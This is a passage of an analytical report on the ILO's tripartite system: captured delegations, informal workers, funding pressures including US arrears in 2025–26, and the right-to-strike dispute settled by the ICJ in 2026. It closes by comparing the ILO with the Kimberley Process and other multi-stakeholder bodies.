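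By then Germany had left the ILO, Italy had given notice, and Western governments hoped to have the Soviet Union as an ally. The approach of war influenced the vote more than the meaning of "employer" did. When the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, the employers again tried and failed to keep its delegates out.

The Conference has sometimes been stricter. In 1945 it refused to seat Argentina's worker delegate, reasoning that an agreement with workers' organisations presupposes they are free. If it had applied this test consistently, much of the world would have had no worker delegate for most of the 20th century.

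A serious argument for leniency toward controlled delegations is that a country that leaves the ILO also leaves most of its supervision. Worker delegates could file the 1982 complaint about Solidarity because communist Poland was still a member and had ratified the Conventions on union rights. Excluding every controlled delegation would have protected the voting system, but it might also have prevented complaints like that one.

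#### State-run unions today

Chinese law allows only one national union federation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which works under the leadership of the Communist Party and supplies China's worker delegates. In 2011 the Workers' group elected one of the federation's officials to a full seat on the Governing Body, so free unions have at times chosen to work with a state-run one. In Belarus, the state-backed federation is now the only organisation left to consult, so its nominee is valid by the reasoning that protected the Italian delegate.

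Recent objections also come from countries with independent unions. Malaysia sent no worker delegate to the 2025 Conference. Newswav's *MTUC claims it was excluded from ILC Conference, former sec-gen clarifies* reports that the Malaysian Trades Union Congress (MTUC) complained to the Credentials Committee. It said the delegation had 40 government officials and eight employer representatives, but nobody from MTUC.

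The human resources ministry called the accusation of deliberate exclusion malicious. It explained in The Sun's *No worker representation in ILC due to MTUC not having official leadership* that in February a court had ordered new MTUC leadership elections, which had then been postponed from May to August. Whether or not the exclusion was deliberate, Malaysian workers had no vote that June. Under the rule on incomplete delegations, Malaysian employers should have lost their vote too, while the government kept both of its votes.

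Indian unions objected at the same Conference to the make-up of India's workers' delegation. *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting* is a partisan account, since it appeared in People's Democracy, which is published by a communist party close to one of the complaining federations. But India has around a dozen rival national federations, so the discretion that the Permanent Court left to governments matters a lot there.

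The number of objections is a poor measure of this kind of capture. A union that takes orders from its government will not object to its own nomination, and a banned union may have nobody left to object, though foreign unions can object on its behalf, as they did over Italy.

### Workers and firms outside the organisations

Even free unions and employers' associations may represent only a small part of the people they speak for. In the mainly rich countries of the OECD, about 15% of employees belong to a union, half the share of the mid-1980s. Many workers have informal jobs, which lack basic legal and social protection. They make up about 60% of workers worldwide and as many as 90% in parts of the Global South, according to the Ford Foundation, an American charity that supports workers' groups. On the employers' side, Jakovleski and colleagues cite ILO estimates that over 90% of the world's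 micro and small enterprises are informal, and many larger companies don't belong to their national employers' association either.

Low membership does not prove capture, because a union with few members can still win a safety rule that protects everyone. Better evidence would be a pattern of the groups favouring their members at outsiders' expense, or using their votes to keep outsiders from getting votes.

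#### Resistance to sharing power

There is some evidence that employers and unions have protected their role in the ILO from other groups. Juan Somavía, who became Director-General in 1999, wanted the ILO to work more closely with civil society and had to assure employers and workers that this would not dilute their role. In 2002 the two groups agreed on a resolution that reaffirmed the existing structure. The secretariat also had to consult them whenever it planned to work with civil society organisations. Research by the political scientist Lucio Baccaro, cited by Jakovleski and colleagues, found that employers and unions had used their votes to block further attempts to adapt the tripartite model.

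Much of the early work on informal jobs therefore came from the ILO's own staff. An insider's history quoted by Jakovleski and colleagues describes officials working on the subject "if not in open defiance certainly in open non-compliance" with what the groups wanted. The secretariat later partnered with civil society to reach informal workers, and those partners gained some influence over policy.

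The groups have been much more willing to adopt standards for informal workers than to give them votes. In 2015 the Conference almost unanimously adopted a Recommendation on moving from the informal to the formal economy. This fits Jakovleski and colleagues' theory that the groups tolerate change as long as it does not affect their own position. It also counts against the stronger charge that they ignore everyone else.

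They also have a reasonable argument for caution. A street vendor, a home-based garment worker and a day labourer on a farm may want different things, and no organisation represents all of them. Jakovleski and colleagues accept that this diversity makes a formal seat hard to design, and suggest starting with consultative status for more organisations that represent informal workers. Those organisations could then join discussions and, for some violations, trigger the ILO's supervisory procedures.

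#### How domestic and platform workers gained influence

Domestic workers gained influence without votes of their own. They built national unions and then an international federation, and worked through the Workers' group, which could put their demands to a vote. In 2011 the Conference adopted Convention No. 189 on domestic work. In 2025 their federation, the IDWF, joined the Council of Global Unions, which brings together the main international union bodies.

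Convention No. 189 has been useful even in countries that have not ratified it, such as Indonesia. In April 2026 Indonesia passed a law on domestic workers' rights after a 22-year campaign, and the Ford Foundation gives the Convention part of the credit. Campaigners who kept going for that long might have succeeded anyway, but the Convention at least gave them a list of demands that other governments had accepted.

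Platform workers followed a similar path. Unions and workers' groups spent more than a decade getting platform work onto the Conference's agenda, over objections from technology companies and employers. Union bodies and legal networks trained drivers, couriers and data labellers to lobby governments and take part in the negotiations. Convention No. 193 includes some of what they asked for, such as explanations of automated decisions.

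This kind of influence depends on the goodwill of the unions that hold the votes. The Ford Foundation acknowledges that formal unions can dilute informal workers' demands when speaking on their behalf. Many countries also bar self-employed workers from bargaining collectively, so these workers struggle to build organisations that could claim to be representative.

The foundation proposes that donors pay for lawyers, researchers and a permanent presence in Geneva. Employers' associations already have specialised lawyers and lobbyists, so the money would narrow the gap between them and workers' groups. It would also make some workers' groups depend on foundations instead of dues, and they would then have to satisfy their donors as well as their members.

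### Money

The Congressional Research Service's *The International Labor Organization (ILO)* describes the ILO's two main sources of income. Member states pay compulsory contributions to the regular budget, based on the size of their economies. Governments and other donors also make voluntary contributions for particular projects. The Employers' and Workers' groups pay nothing towards the regular budget. They also have less say over the budget than over standards, because a committee of government representatives examines it before the Conference votes. The ILO's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2023) records a complaint that this committee is not tripartite.

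Showing that money had captured the ILO would require finding decisions that changed to suit a donor. Large gifts and debts create an opportunity for influence but don't prove it.

#### Tobacco companies

The ILO formed 243 partnerships with non-state bodies between 2008 and 2015, and 56% of them involved private companies. Its rules require partnerships to respect ILO principles, remain impartial and give no partner preferential treatment.

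Two agreements with the tobacco industry tested those rules. Japan Tobacco International and a foundation backed by several tobacco companies had given the ILO more than $15 million for projects against child labour in tobacco growing. In 2017 public health groups called on the ILO to stop taking the money. They argued that the partnerships improved the companies' image while low prices for farmers' leaf helped keep children in the fields. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty also requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

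Supporters of the projects, including employers and several African governments, replied that the children needed help no matter who paid for it, and that tobacco supported millions of livelihoods. The Governing Body postponed a decision more than once. Both agreements expired in 2018, and the ILO did not renew them.

No one has shown that tobacco money changed an ILO standard. An effect on research and priorities is harder to rule out, because a project funded by tobacco leaf buyers is unlikely to focus on the prices they pay. The same concern would apply if frontier AI developers funded an AI body's research, since they would know far more about the subject than most of the officials spending their money.

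#### The American withdrawal, 1977 to 1980

The United States has put far more financial pressure on the ILO than any company. Relations soured in 1970, when a new Director-General appointed a Soviet official to a senior post. In November 1975 the United States gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. According to *The United States and the ILO*, a British government memo, the immediate trigger was the Conference's decision to admit observers from the Palestine Liberation Organization.

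American unions pushed hard for the notice. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records Secretary of State Henry Kissinger telling the UN Secretary-General that the American labour movement was "not used to losing" and warning that the unions would turn to Congress if the administration did not act. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had a voice in the Workers' group like any other country's unions, but it could also threaten the ILO with the loss of its largest contributor.

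The official American complaints were about principle. The United States objected that tripartism was eroding because more and more employer and worker delegates were under their governments' control. It also objected to selective criticism of human rights abuses, lack of due process and the growing role of politics. President Carter ended American membership in November 1977 and promised to return once the ILO was "again true to its proper principles and procedures" (Carter, 1977, *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*).

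The United States had been paying a quarter of the budget. The ILO cut $42.3 million from its planned spending for 1978 and 1979 and reduced its staff. The United States rejoined in February 1980. Carter (1980), in *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, again listed the loss of delegates' independence among the reasons for leaving.

It is difficult to say whether the pressure worked. American officials asked themselves this before the withdrawal. In one memo published by the U.S. State Department, an official asked whether Western allies supported reform because they agreed with it or only because they wanted the United States to stay, and called the question "perhaps unanswerable". The ILO did not expel the Soviet bloc's delegates, so the United States returned without getting what it had asked for in its first complaint.

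In this case, a rich member used its money to overrule votes it had lost, which looks like an attempt at capture. But part of its complaint was that other governments had already captured employer and worker seats, and it was largely right about that.

#### The financial crisis of 2025 and 2026

This time the United States, whose share of the ILO's regular budget is 22%, has stayed in the organization but stopped paying. By 29 May 2026 it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million) for 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to Le Poidevin and Farge (2026), reporting for Reuters. That equals about 70% of the total arrears in July, which stood at 368 million francs. China and Germany were also behind in April, according to IndustriALL's *ILO Financial Crisis Workers Rights Under Threat* (2026).

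The cuts began with projects. In February 2025 the ILO Staff Union (2025) was already asking management to suspend outside recruitment so that threatened staff could move into vacant posts. IndustriALL reports that by April 2026 about 50 projects had closed and 200 people had lost their jobs, apparently on projects funded by the US government. It says up to 295 more posts were at risk.

The reform plan that followed was smaller. It would cut about 120 posts and $116.3 million in spending by 2028–29, according to a Thai-language report on the ILO's arrears (Prachatai, 2026). The report adds that the United States planned to pay nothing in its next budget year either.

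The dispute over the ILO's deputy head is the clearest recent example of money affecting who holds a post there. The biggest contributor usually gets this job, so it usually goes to an American, but the United States had left its bills unpaid for two and a half years. Diplomats told Le Poidevin and Farge that the Director-General wanted at least $50 million of the debt by a fixed date. One of them called this an ultimatum, which the ILO denied. By late July the ILO had withdrawn the American official's appointment.

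Under Article 13 of the Constitution, a member state also loses its vote when its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years, unless the Conference makes an exception. If the United States pays nothing before January 2027, it will probably reach that threshold.

The UN also has arrears, even though only states vote in its General Assembly, so tripartism is not to blame for the ILO's. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026 and still had a $4.2 billion payment problem in October. Tripartism may also have gained the ILO some supporters. In September, *US trade associations urge Trump to restore ILO funding* (Singsit, 2026) reported that ten American business groups had asked the Trump administration to resume its support for the ILO.

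The business groups' appeal is understandable, because some companies benefit from the ILO's work. Clothing brands, for example, benefit from Better Work, a programme that the ILO runs with the World Bank's private-sector arm to improve conditions in garment factories. It covered more than 1,400 factories in the late 2010s. If the programme shrank, companies that buy from these factories would have to pay for more of their own checks. But the appeal doesn't oblige any government to pay, and the employers have no budget contribution of their own to offer instead.

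The Employers' and Workers' groups hold half the votes when the Governing Body elects the ILO's Director-General. On 30 October 2026, the heads of the main international employers' and union organisations agreed to back the incumbent, Gilbert Houngbo, in the election on 16 November, according to *Internationale Arbeitsorganisation* (2026), a report in the Swiss weekly WOZ. Houngbo's remaining challenger was Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, who opposed the emphasis on austerity and wanted more work on labour rights and standards.

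If both groups voted as blocs, Houngbo would need only one government's vote. Two groups that pay nothing into the regular budget could therefore decide almost on their own who would manage the cuts. WOZ also reports that the union leaders' decision annoyed their member unions, which can at least vote those leaders out.

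## The dispute over the right to strike, 1989 to 2026

Convention No. 87 protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. The ILO's supervisory bodies gradually interpreted it as including a right to strike. The Employers' group began openly rejecting that interpretation in 1989, and in 2012 it refused to discuss strike cases, which stopped the Committee on Standards from hearing any cases. The International Court of Justice ruled against the employers' view in May 2026.

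### How strikes entered the Convention

In 1952, in a case about Jamaica, the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, but it didn't yet tie the right to Convention No. 87. The Committee of Experts made that link cautiously in 1959, when it wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention. By 1992 it said outright that Article 3, which lets unions organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", covers strikes. The International Court of Justice lists five commissions of inquiry between 1971 and 2023 that took the same view, including the one on Poland.

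The ILO secretariat's background paper, *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers’ group* (ILO, 2023), states that the Committee of Experts has held this reading "for over 70 years". The Court's more precise chronology shows that the position hardened over three decades. Such a gradual change is hard to oppose because no single statement looks like a new rule.

There were a few early objections. In 1953 the employers' spokesperson on the Committee on Freedom of Association said that no international instrument authorised ILO bodies to judge national strike laws. A Swiss government delegate argued in 1973 that the drafting history showed the Convention didn't cover strikes. East Germany made a similar complaint in 1986, when the Committee on Standards was discussing Syria.

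### Why the employers objected in 1989

At the 1989 Conference a Swedish employer complained of "over-interpretations" in the experts' report, especially of Convention No. 87, and said that only the International Court of Justice could authoritatively interpret a Convention. The disagreement sharpened in 1990, after the experts claimed that their readings were valid and generally recognised unless the Court contradicted them. The employers replied that nothing in the ILO Constitution gave the experts that power. They also said that the right to strike "touched directly on employers' interests".

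Employers objected partly to how detailed the rules had become. The supervisory bodies had gone from deciding whether workers could strike to deciding what conditions a law could impose, such as limits in essential services. In a 2014 paper quoted by the ILO, the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) said that the experts found 90 to 98% of the restrictions they examined incompatible with the Convention. The experts mostly write about laws they already suspect, so the figure is less damning than it sounds, but it still shows how much strike law they had produced without a vote by employers, workers or governments.

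The end of the Cold War probably also contributed to the employers' objection. In the 1980s the right to strike was useful for criticizing communist governments, and Western employers had little reason to weaken it while Solidarity was illegal in Poland. Solidarity regained its legal status two months before the 1989 Conference. This is an inference from the timing, and the employers themselves gave legal reasons.

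### The breakdown of 2012

For more than 20 years the objection had little practical effect. In June 2012, the Committee of Experts presented a survey of the fundamental Conventions that again discussed strikes. The Employers' group called the experts' comments on strikes illegitimate and refused to discuss cases that involved a right to strike. As a result, the Employers' and Workers' groups couldn't agree on a list of cases, and for the first time in its history the Committee on Standards examined none that year.

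The stoppage affected every Convention, so governments that the experts had criticised over forced labour escaped public questioning along with those that had banned strikes.

The employers had only a third of the committee's votes, and their veto came from the custom of settling the list by agreement. The workers and most governments could in principle have outvoted them and imposed a list, but the committee would then have had to question governments with one of its three groups unwilling to take part.

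Bellace's *The ILO and the right to strike* (2014) reports that the employers' position surprised many people involved in the ILO's work. *From the Shop Floor to World Court*, a pro-union article on OnLabor, suggests that the employers were reacting to the growing force of ILO case law in courts and trade agreements. The dates fit this explanation, since the EU's Court of Justice cited Convention No. 87 in two judgments on collective action in 2007, and the European Court of Human Rights drew on ILO interpretations of it in a case against Turkey in 2008. The experts' opinions were still not binding, but employers could now face them in court. This explains the timing of the confrontation better than the employers' legal argument, which they had been making since 1989.

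### The truce of 2015

In 2013 the employers asked for a disclaimer in the experts' reports stating that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved the experts' views. The experts instead wrote a description of their own mandate, which the Governing Body welcomed by consensus in March 2014. *The Request for an Advisory Opinion* (ILO, 2023), the file that the ILO later sent to the Court, reproduces this description. In it, the experts called their opinions "non-binding", as the employers wanted, but also said that they "must determine the legal scope, content and meaning" of Conventions, so each side could quote part of it in support of its position.

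Unions held a day of action in more than 60 countries in February 2015, according to IndustriALL. That month the Employers' and Workers' groups issued a joint statement recognising the right of workers and employers to take industrial action in support of their legitimate interests. The groups did not say whether this right came from Convention No. 87. The governments on the Governing Body went further and declared that freedom of association could not be fully realised without a right to strike.

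There was no clear majority in 2015 for asking the Court, according to *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). The truce let the Committee on Standards continue its work but left it silent on the disputed point. From 2012 until the Court's opinion, its conclusions on Convention No. 87 avoided the right to strike, while the Committee of Experts kept commenting on it. A government with restrictive strike laws could expect criticism of them from the experts in December but not from the tripartite committee in June.

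### The referral of 2023

Article 37(1) of the ILO Constitution requires any dispute over the interpretation of a Convention to be "referred for decision" to the International Court of Justice. The ILO had put six questions to the Court's predecessor, the last in 1932, and none to the present Court. In its submission, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Right to Strike at the International Court of Justice*, the ILO explained that no disagreement since 1932 had been as intense or as long as the one over the right to strike.

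The Workers' group asked for a referral to the Court in July 2023, and 36 governments, most of them European, supported it. The employers had been saying since 1989 that only the Court could settle the meaning of a Convention, but they opposed the request because they wanted more negotiation first and considered the Court a last resort. The workers answered that negotiation could not produce a compromise, because the Convention either protects strikes or does not.

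The first dispute was over procedure, with the employers insisting that the request go through the tripartite group that screens the Governing Body's agenda. The secretariat replied that this group had no power to block a procedure laid down in the Constitution. In any case, 16 members of the Governing Body, or 12 members of either the Workers' group or the Employers' group, can force a special meeting. All 14 worker members signed a request for one. The Governing Body had held only three special meetings before, the latest in 1970, and its chairperson had called all of them voluntarily.

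The special meeting took place on 10 November 2023, and all 56 members voted or abstained. HAMK's *ILO*, a union web page, breaks down the result:

| Group | For referral | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 19 | 7 | 2 |
| Employers | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Workers | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 21 | 2 |

The employers and workers cancelled each other out, so the governments decided the matter. What had been missing in 2015 was a government majority.

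The employers had used the same rule to call a special meeting for the following day. They proposed that the 2024 Conference start work on a protocol to Convention No. 87 that would fix the scope and limits of the right to strike. The Governing Body rejected the proposal and said it would consider what to do next once it had the Court's opinion.

In their original request, the workers also asked whether the Committee of Experts was competent to derive a right to strike from the Convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body dropped this second question from the final text. IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* nevertheless describes the vote as being about whether the experts' guidance is the only legitimate ILO guidance on strikes, which is much closer to the dropped question than to the one the Governing Body sent.

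### The case for and against a right to strike

Both sides accepted the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter can then use the drafting history to confirm that meaning, or to determine the meaning if the first step leaves it unclear or leads to an absurd result.

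The workers' best argument is that a union needs the right to strike to serve its purpose. Article 10 of Convention No. 87 defines a workers' organisation as one that furthers and defends workers' interests. If the law lets workers form a union but forbids them to strike, an employer can ignore its demands. Judge Sarah Cleveland made a similar argument in a declaration attached to the opinion.

Long practice also supported the workers' position. The Committee on Freedom of Association had linked strikes to Convention No. 87 since 1977. This is awkward for the employers, who sit on the committee and reject the case law it helped to build.

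The employers first pointed out that the treaty's drafters had listed unions' rights to write their own rules, elect their representatives and organise their administration, but had not mentioned strikes, the most contentious thing unions do. They also relied on a principle that, when a treaty's wording is unclear, the reading that imposes the lighter duty should prevail.

Their strongest evidence was the drafting record. Before the 1948 Conference, the secretariat asked governments whether the new treaty should leave open the question of public officials' right to strike. Its summary of the replies said that several governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the proposed Convention dealt only with freedom of association and not with strikes. The secretariat then left the subject out of the draft. Defenders of the right point out that the question was about public officials,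 and that only a few governments commented on strikes in general.

The employers' argument about authority matters more for institutional design. Employers, workers and governments all voted on the text of Convention No. 87 in 1948. If a committee of jurists can add a detailed strike code to it decades later, the employers argued, their vote protected them much less than they had thought. Workers replied that nobody can check whether a state complies with a treaty without deciding what the treaty means. In their view, the experts' readings stand until the Court corrects them.

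### The opinion of 21 May 2026

The Governing Body had asked the Court for an urgent answer, but the answer took two and a half years. Because of the ILO's structure, the Court invited six organisations representing employers, workers and cooperatives to take part alongside states. Wolters Kluwer lists 21 states in favour of the right to strike and six against: Bangladesh, Belize, Costa Rica, Japan, Panama and Switzerland. The 21 include the United States, which withdrew its written arguments a month before the hearings.

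The Court decided by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that the word "activities" is broad, that striking is one of the main ways unions defend their members, and that the Convention's silence on strikes does not exclude them. The Convention contains some express limits, such as letting states decide how far it applies to the police and armed forces, but none excludes strikes.

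#### No agreed practice

The workers' side hoped that the decades of practice would do more to support its case. Under the Vienna Convention, the way states apply a treaty can settle its meaning, but only if it shows that the parties agree. The Court found that a significant majority of the states bound by Convention No. 87 had accepted the supervisory bodies' reading, but a number of others had opposed it, which ruled out agreement. The supervisory bodies' own statements could not make up for the lack of agreement, because they are not the conduct of states.

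The Employers' group had a vote on the treaty's text in 1948, but only states are parties to the treaty, so the group's three decades of objections counted only to the extent that governments took them up.

The Court then based a "common understanding" on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that expressly protects the right to strike. All but eight of the states bound by Convention No. 87 are parties to it. This is the least convincing part of the opinion. The Court had just held that open disagreement ruled out an agreed practice, and it is hard to see why the same disagreement did not rule out a common understanding. The Covenant also deals with strikes in a separate clause, which could equally suggest that its drafters did not think freedom of association covered them. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with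 the outcome but argues that the Court needed reasoning more consistent with state consent.

#### "Great weight"

The Court used the remaining evidence only to confirm its reading, and it considered the drafting history inconclusive. The employers' side had argued that ILO practice gives this history special importance because it records what employers, workers and governments negotiated. The Court saw no such rule and applied the ordinary law of treaties. Gupta (2026) criticises this choice in *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?*

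The Court also held that it "may" give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, a phrase from a 2010 judgment about the UN Human Rights Committee. It added that it has no obligation to follow these bodies, and it did not call their views binding. The Committee of Experts still gained from this, because lawyers can now quote the phrase whenever a court considers the Committee's reading of a Convention.

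### The dissents and the open questions

Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud dissented. *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN world court* (UN Geneva, 2026) reports that Tomka thought the Convention protected the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organisations, but not particular forms of collective economic action. Xue called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation".

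Tomka also raised a procedural problem, which Julia Emtseva describes in *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). The Governing Body had deliberately not asked about the experts' authority to interpret. Tomka argued that the Court had answered that question anyway by giving the experts' views great weight. Dalveer Bhandari, who was in the majority, preferred "due weight", judged case by case, because the ILO's supervisory bodies lack the quasi-judicial authority of the UN's human rights committees.

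Tomka's objection has some force, but the Court left much of the question undecided. The opinion does not settle whether the ILO has authorised the experts to write rules on strikes, which is a separate matter from whether a court may find their views persuasive.

The Court's opinion also doesn't address the content, scope or conditions of the right to strike. It leaves open whether a government can require two weeks' notice, ban strikes in hospitals or impose a cooling-off period. This matters because most disputes are about restrictions of this kind. The union confederation ITUC counted 131 countries that restricted or prohibited strikes in 2025, or 87% of those it surveyed. Some of those restrictions may be lawful, but the opinion gives no test for telling which. *Winning the Right, Losing the Protection?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) warns of the drawbacks of confirming a right without defining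 its limits.

### The reaction at the ILO

The ITUC welcomed the opinion the next day and said it restored legal certainty (STTK, *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected*, 2026). The IOE had said after the 2023 vote that it acknowledged a right to strike and would keep pressing for the ILO's constituents to define the right's scope, which the opinion left it free to do.

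The Conference met within weeks, and the Committee on Standards heard its cases, which it had not done in 2012. The employers' and workers' groups also agreed on the platform work Convention. This suggests that the employers did not retaliate for their defeat, but it does not show that they had accepted the experts' strike rules. In July, Wolters Kluwer wrote that the opinion could lead either to renewed cooperation or to further conflict.

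The Governing Body still had to decide on follow-up, as it had promised in 2023. In October, *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) still discussed the opinion's "potential application" in the ILO. By then, relations between the two groups were good enough for their leaders to back the same candidate for Director-General in the Governing Body's November election. A better test of whether the dispute is over will be whether the Committee on Standards mentions strikes in its conclusions again.

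It is also unclear how far the opinion is binding. Advisory opinions normally are not, and Wolters Kluwer treats this one the same way. But Article 37(1) refers disputes to the Court "for decision", and the Governing Body stressed those words in its resolution. The employers would struggle to argue inside the ILO that the question is still open, especially after insisting for so long that the Court had final authority.

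### Capture, dissent or a gap in the Constitution

The employers were bargaining hard for their members, which is not capture. Their legal case was also respectable. Four of the 14 judges rejected the right to strike, and even the majority found that the drafting history was inconclusive and that states disagreed.

The employers' dissent was legitimate, but their methods are harder to defend. They could have gone on recording their disagreement, or asked the Governing Body to consult the Court. Instead they used the case list as leverage, which the custom of consensus allowed them to do. This harmed others, including workers whose complaints had nothing to do with strikes. The employers then resisted a ruling from the only body whose authority they recognised.

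The ILO Constitution made it easier to leave the dispute unresolved. It makes the International Court of Justice the final interpreter and says that disputes "shall" go there, but it requires nobody to send them and sets no deadline. In 1989 an ILO official reminded the Committee on Standards that governments could take their disagreements to the Court, but the ILO referred nothing for 34 years. The workers had little reason to risk losing a reading that already favoured them, and the employers could contest that reading every June without risking a defeat in court. Most governments probably did not want to choose between the two sides.

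Article 37(2) offers another way to resolve the dispute. Since 1946 it has allowed the Governing Body, with the Conference's approval, to make rules for a tribunal that would settle questions of interpretation quickly. Any relevant opinion of the Court would bind the tribunal. The ILO has never set up such a tribunal. In March 2022 the employers opposed using either the Court or a tribunal until the groups had exhausted dialogue.

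A tribunal would suit the remaining questions, such as how much notice of a strike a law may require. These questions are narrow and numerous, and a two-and-a-half-year case in The Hague for each would be impractical. A tribunal would also move power from the negotiating groups to judges, which may be why the groups never created one.

The employers prefer a new text from the Conference, which would have more democratic legitimacy but has poor prospects. A united Workers' group would need few government allies to block it, and a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it. Without a tribunal or a new text, it is still largely up to national courts and the Committee of Experts to work out the limits of the right to strike, though the dispute began over the Committee's authority to do so.

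## Other bodies that seat companies and civil society

In 2012 the Employers' group could stop the ILO's Committee on Standards because the committee customarily settled its list of cases by consensus. The Kimberley Process, an international scheme to keep diamonds from funding wars, has a written rule requiring consensus, and any one government can block a decision.

Three other bodies give companies and civil society groups a formal place. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) sets rules for disclosing what happens to oil, gas and mining money. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees private security companies, and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies wood and paper from well-managed forests.

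| Body | Who sits | Who votes | What binds members | Who checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Governments, with industry and civil society as observers | Governments only, by consensus | National laws that each government passes | Other participants and observers, if the state consents | Exclusion from the certified diamond trade |
| EITI | Countries, companies, civil society | All three | The EITI Standard, while a country stays in | EITI assessors and the Board | Delisting |
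| ICoCA | Governments, security companies, civil society | All three | A code of conduct, plus some laws and contracts | Outside certifiers and the association's staff | Loss of membership |
| FSC | Economic, social and environmental chambers | All three chambers | Certification contracts | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate and of all ties with the FSC |

Four bodies are too few to support statistical conclusions. Countries and companies also chose to join them, mostly because they expected to gain sales or reputation, and the table leaves out any similar body that collapsed early. The cases therefore can't show how often civil society seats work, but they can show that a result is possible or how a particular rule fails. One can then look for the same mechanism at the ILO.

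### The Kimberley Process

Campaigners put conflict diamonds on the agenda. Global Witness, a British group, reported in 1998 that diamonds were funding war in Angola, and Partnership Africa Canada (now IMPACT) made a similar case about Sierra Leone in 2000. UN embargoes on the two countries' uncertified diamonds had failed because rebels smuggled the stones through neighbouring states. Governments, industry and campaigners began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000, and the scheme formally started in January 2003.

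Under the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), a government should attach a certificate to every export of rough diamonds and allow no trade with countries outside the scheme. This restricts market access more than the Maritime Labour Convention does, since a ship from a non-ratifying state can still enter port. Each government applies the scheme, which is not a treaty, through its own laws. According to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), the scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU and its members count as one.

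#### Effect on armed conflict

In *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace*, Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) divided Africa into squares about 55 km wide and compared 689 of them with the rest of the continent from 1997 to 2013. In those 689 squares, geology and river flow made it likely that people could dig diamonds out of riverbeds with simple tools, which is how most conflict diamonds are mined.

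Before the scheme, 8.6% of the diamond squares had a battle in an average year. From 2002 to 2005 that share fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to other areas, and the decline lasted. When Binzel and colleagues added further controls and compared areas within the same country and year, the fall was 4.5 points, still more than half the earlier rate. They found the same pattern after leaving out Angola and Sierra Leone, whose wars ended in 2002. They found no such change in areas suited to gold, which the scheme does not cover.

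This is stronger evidence of a practical effect than any study of ILO ratification offers. But it is evidence for the scheme as a whole, and mainly for its trade rule. It can't show whether the scheme would have done worse without civil society's participation.

#### Observers without a vote

The campaigners who helped to start the Kimberley Process did not get a vote in it. Its *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any participating government present. Industry and civil society attend as observers. They can speak and submit proposals, and they also help review countries' controls, as the World Diamond Council, the industry's own body, explains in *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*.

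Governments can withdraw an observer's invitation at any time, but this also requires consensus, so one friendly government can protect an unpopular observer.

*Paddles for Kimberley* (2010), an agenda for reforming the Kimberley Process, acknowledged that consensus had been important at the start for bringing in all the major diamond countries. The ILO's founders made a similar concession when they let each state refuse any treaty.

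The drawback is that the Kimberley Process has weak compliance checks. Review missions need the consent of the state under review, and the scheme asks everyone involved to keep compliance matters confidential. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, an observer, complained in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit.

The Kimberley Process rarely excludes countries, and exclusion has side effects. It announced that it had readmitted the Central African Republic in November 2024, after a ban of about ten years. The Coalition thinks the embargo, without other measures to support it, encouraged smuggling and violence. IMPACT had traced some of the country's diamonds into the legal trade through Cameroon.

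#### The departures over Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners. In June 2011 the chair of the Kimberley Process, Mathieu Yamba, approved exports from Zimbabwe without the required consent of all member states, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011). The civil society delegation walked out of the meeting in Kinshasa.

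Gooch (2011) wrote in *Global Witness Founding Director’s statement on NGO Coalition walk-out from Kimberley Process* that governments and the diamond industry were not prepared to defend the scheme's founding principles. The civil society groups then announced a boycott of the November plenary. Yamba replied that the plenary would go ahead, and the scheme authorised exports by two companies in Marange. In December Global Witness gave up its observer status, also citing the scheme's failures over Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela.

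The consensus rule should have made these exports harder to approve, because a single government could have stopped them by objecting. But the rules gave civil society groups no right to object, and when the chair bypassed the governments that had that right, the groups could only protest or leave.

IMPACT followed in December 2017 for other reasons. It blamed a failed reform round, certificates that gave buyers false confidence, and personal attacks on civil society members (*Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process*, 2017). The scheme had lost both groups whose reports led to its creation. Other groups stayed, and the Civil Society Coalition still attends.

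#### What counts as a conflict diamond

The scheme covers rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Diamonds from Marange fell outside this definition because the violence there came from the state's own army. Civil society groups have tried for years to widen the definition. IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) reported that the 2019 reform round also ended without meaningful change.

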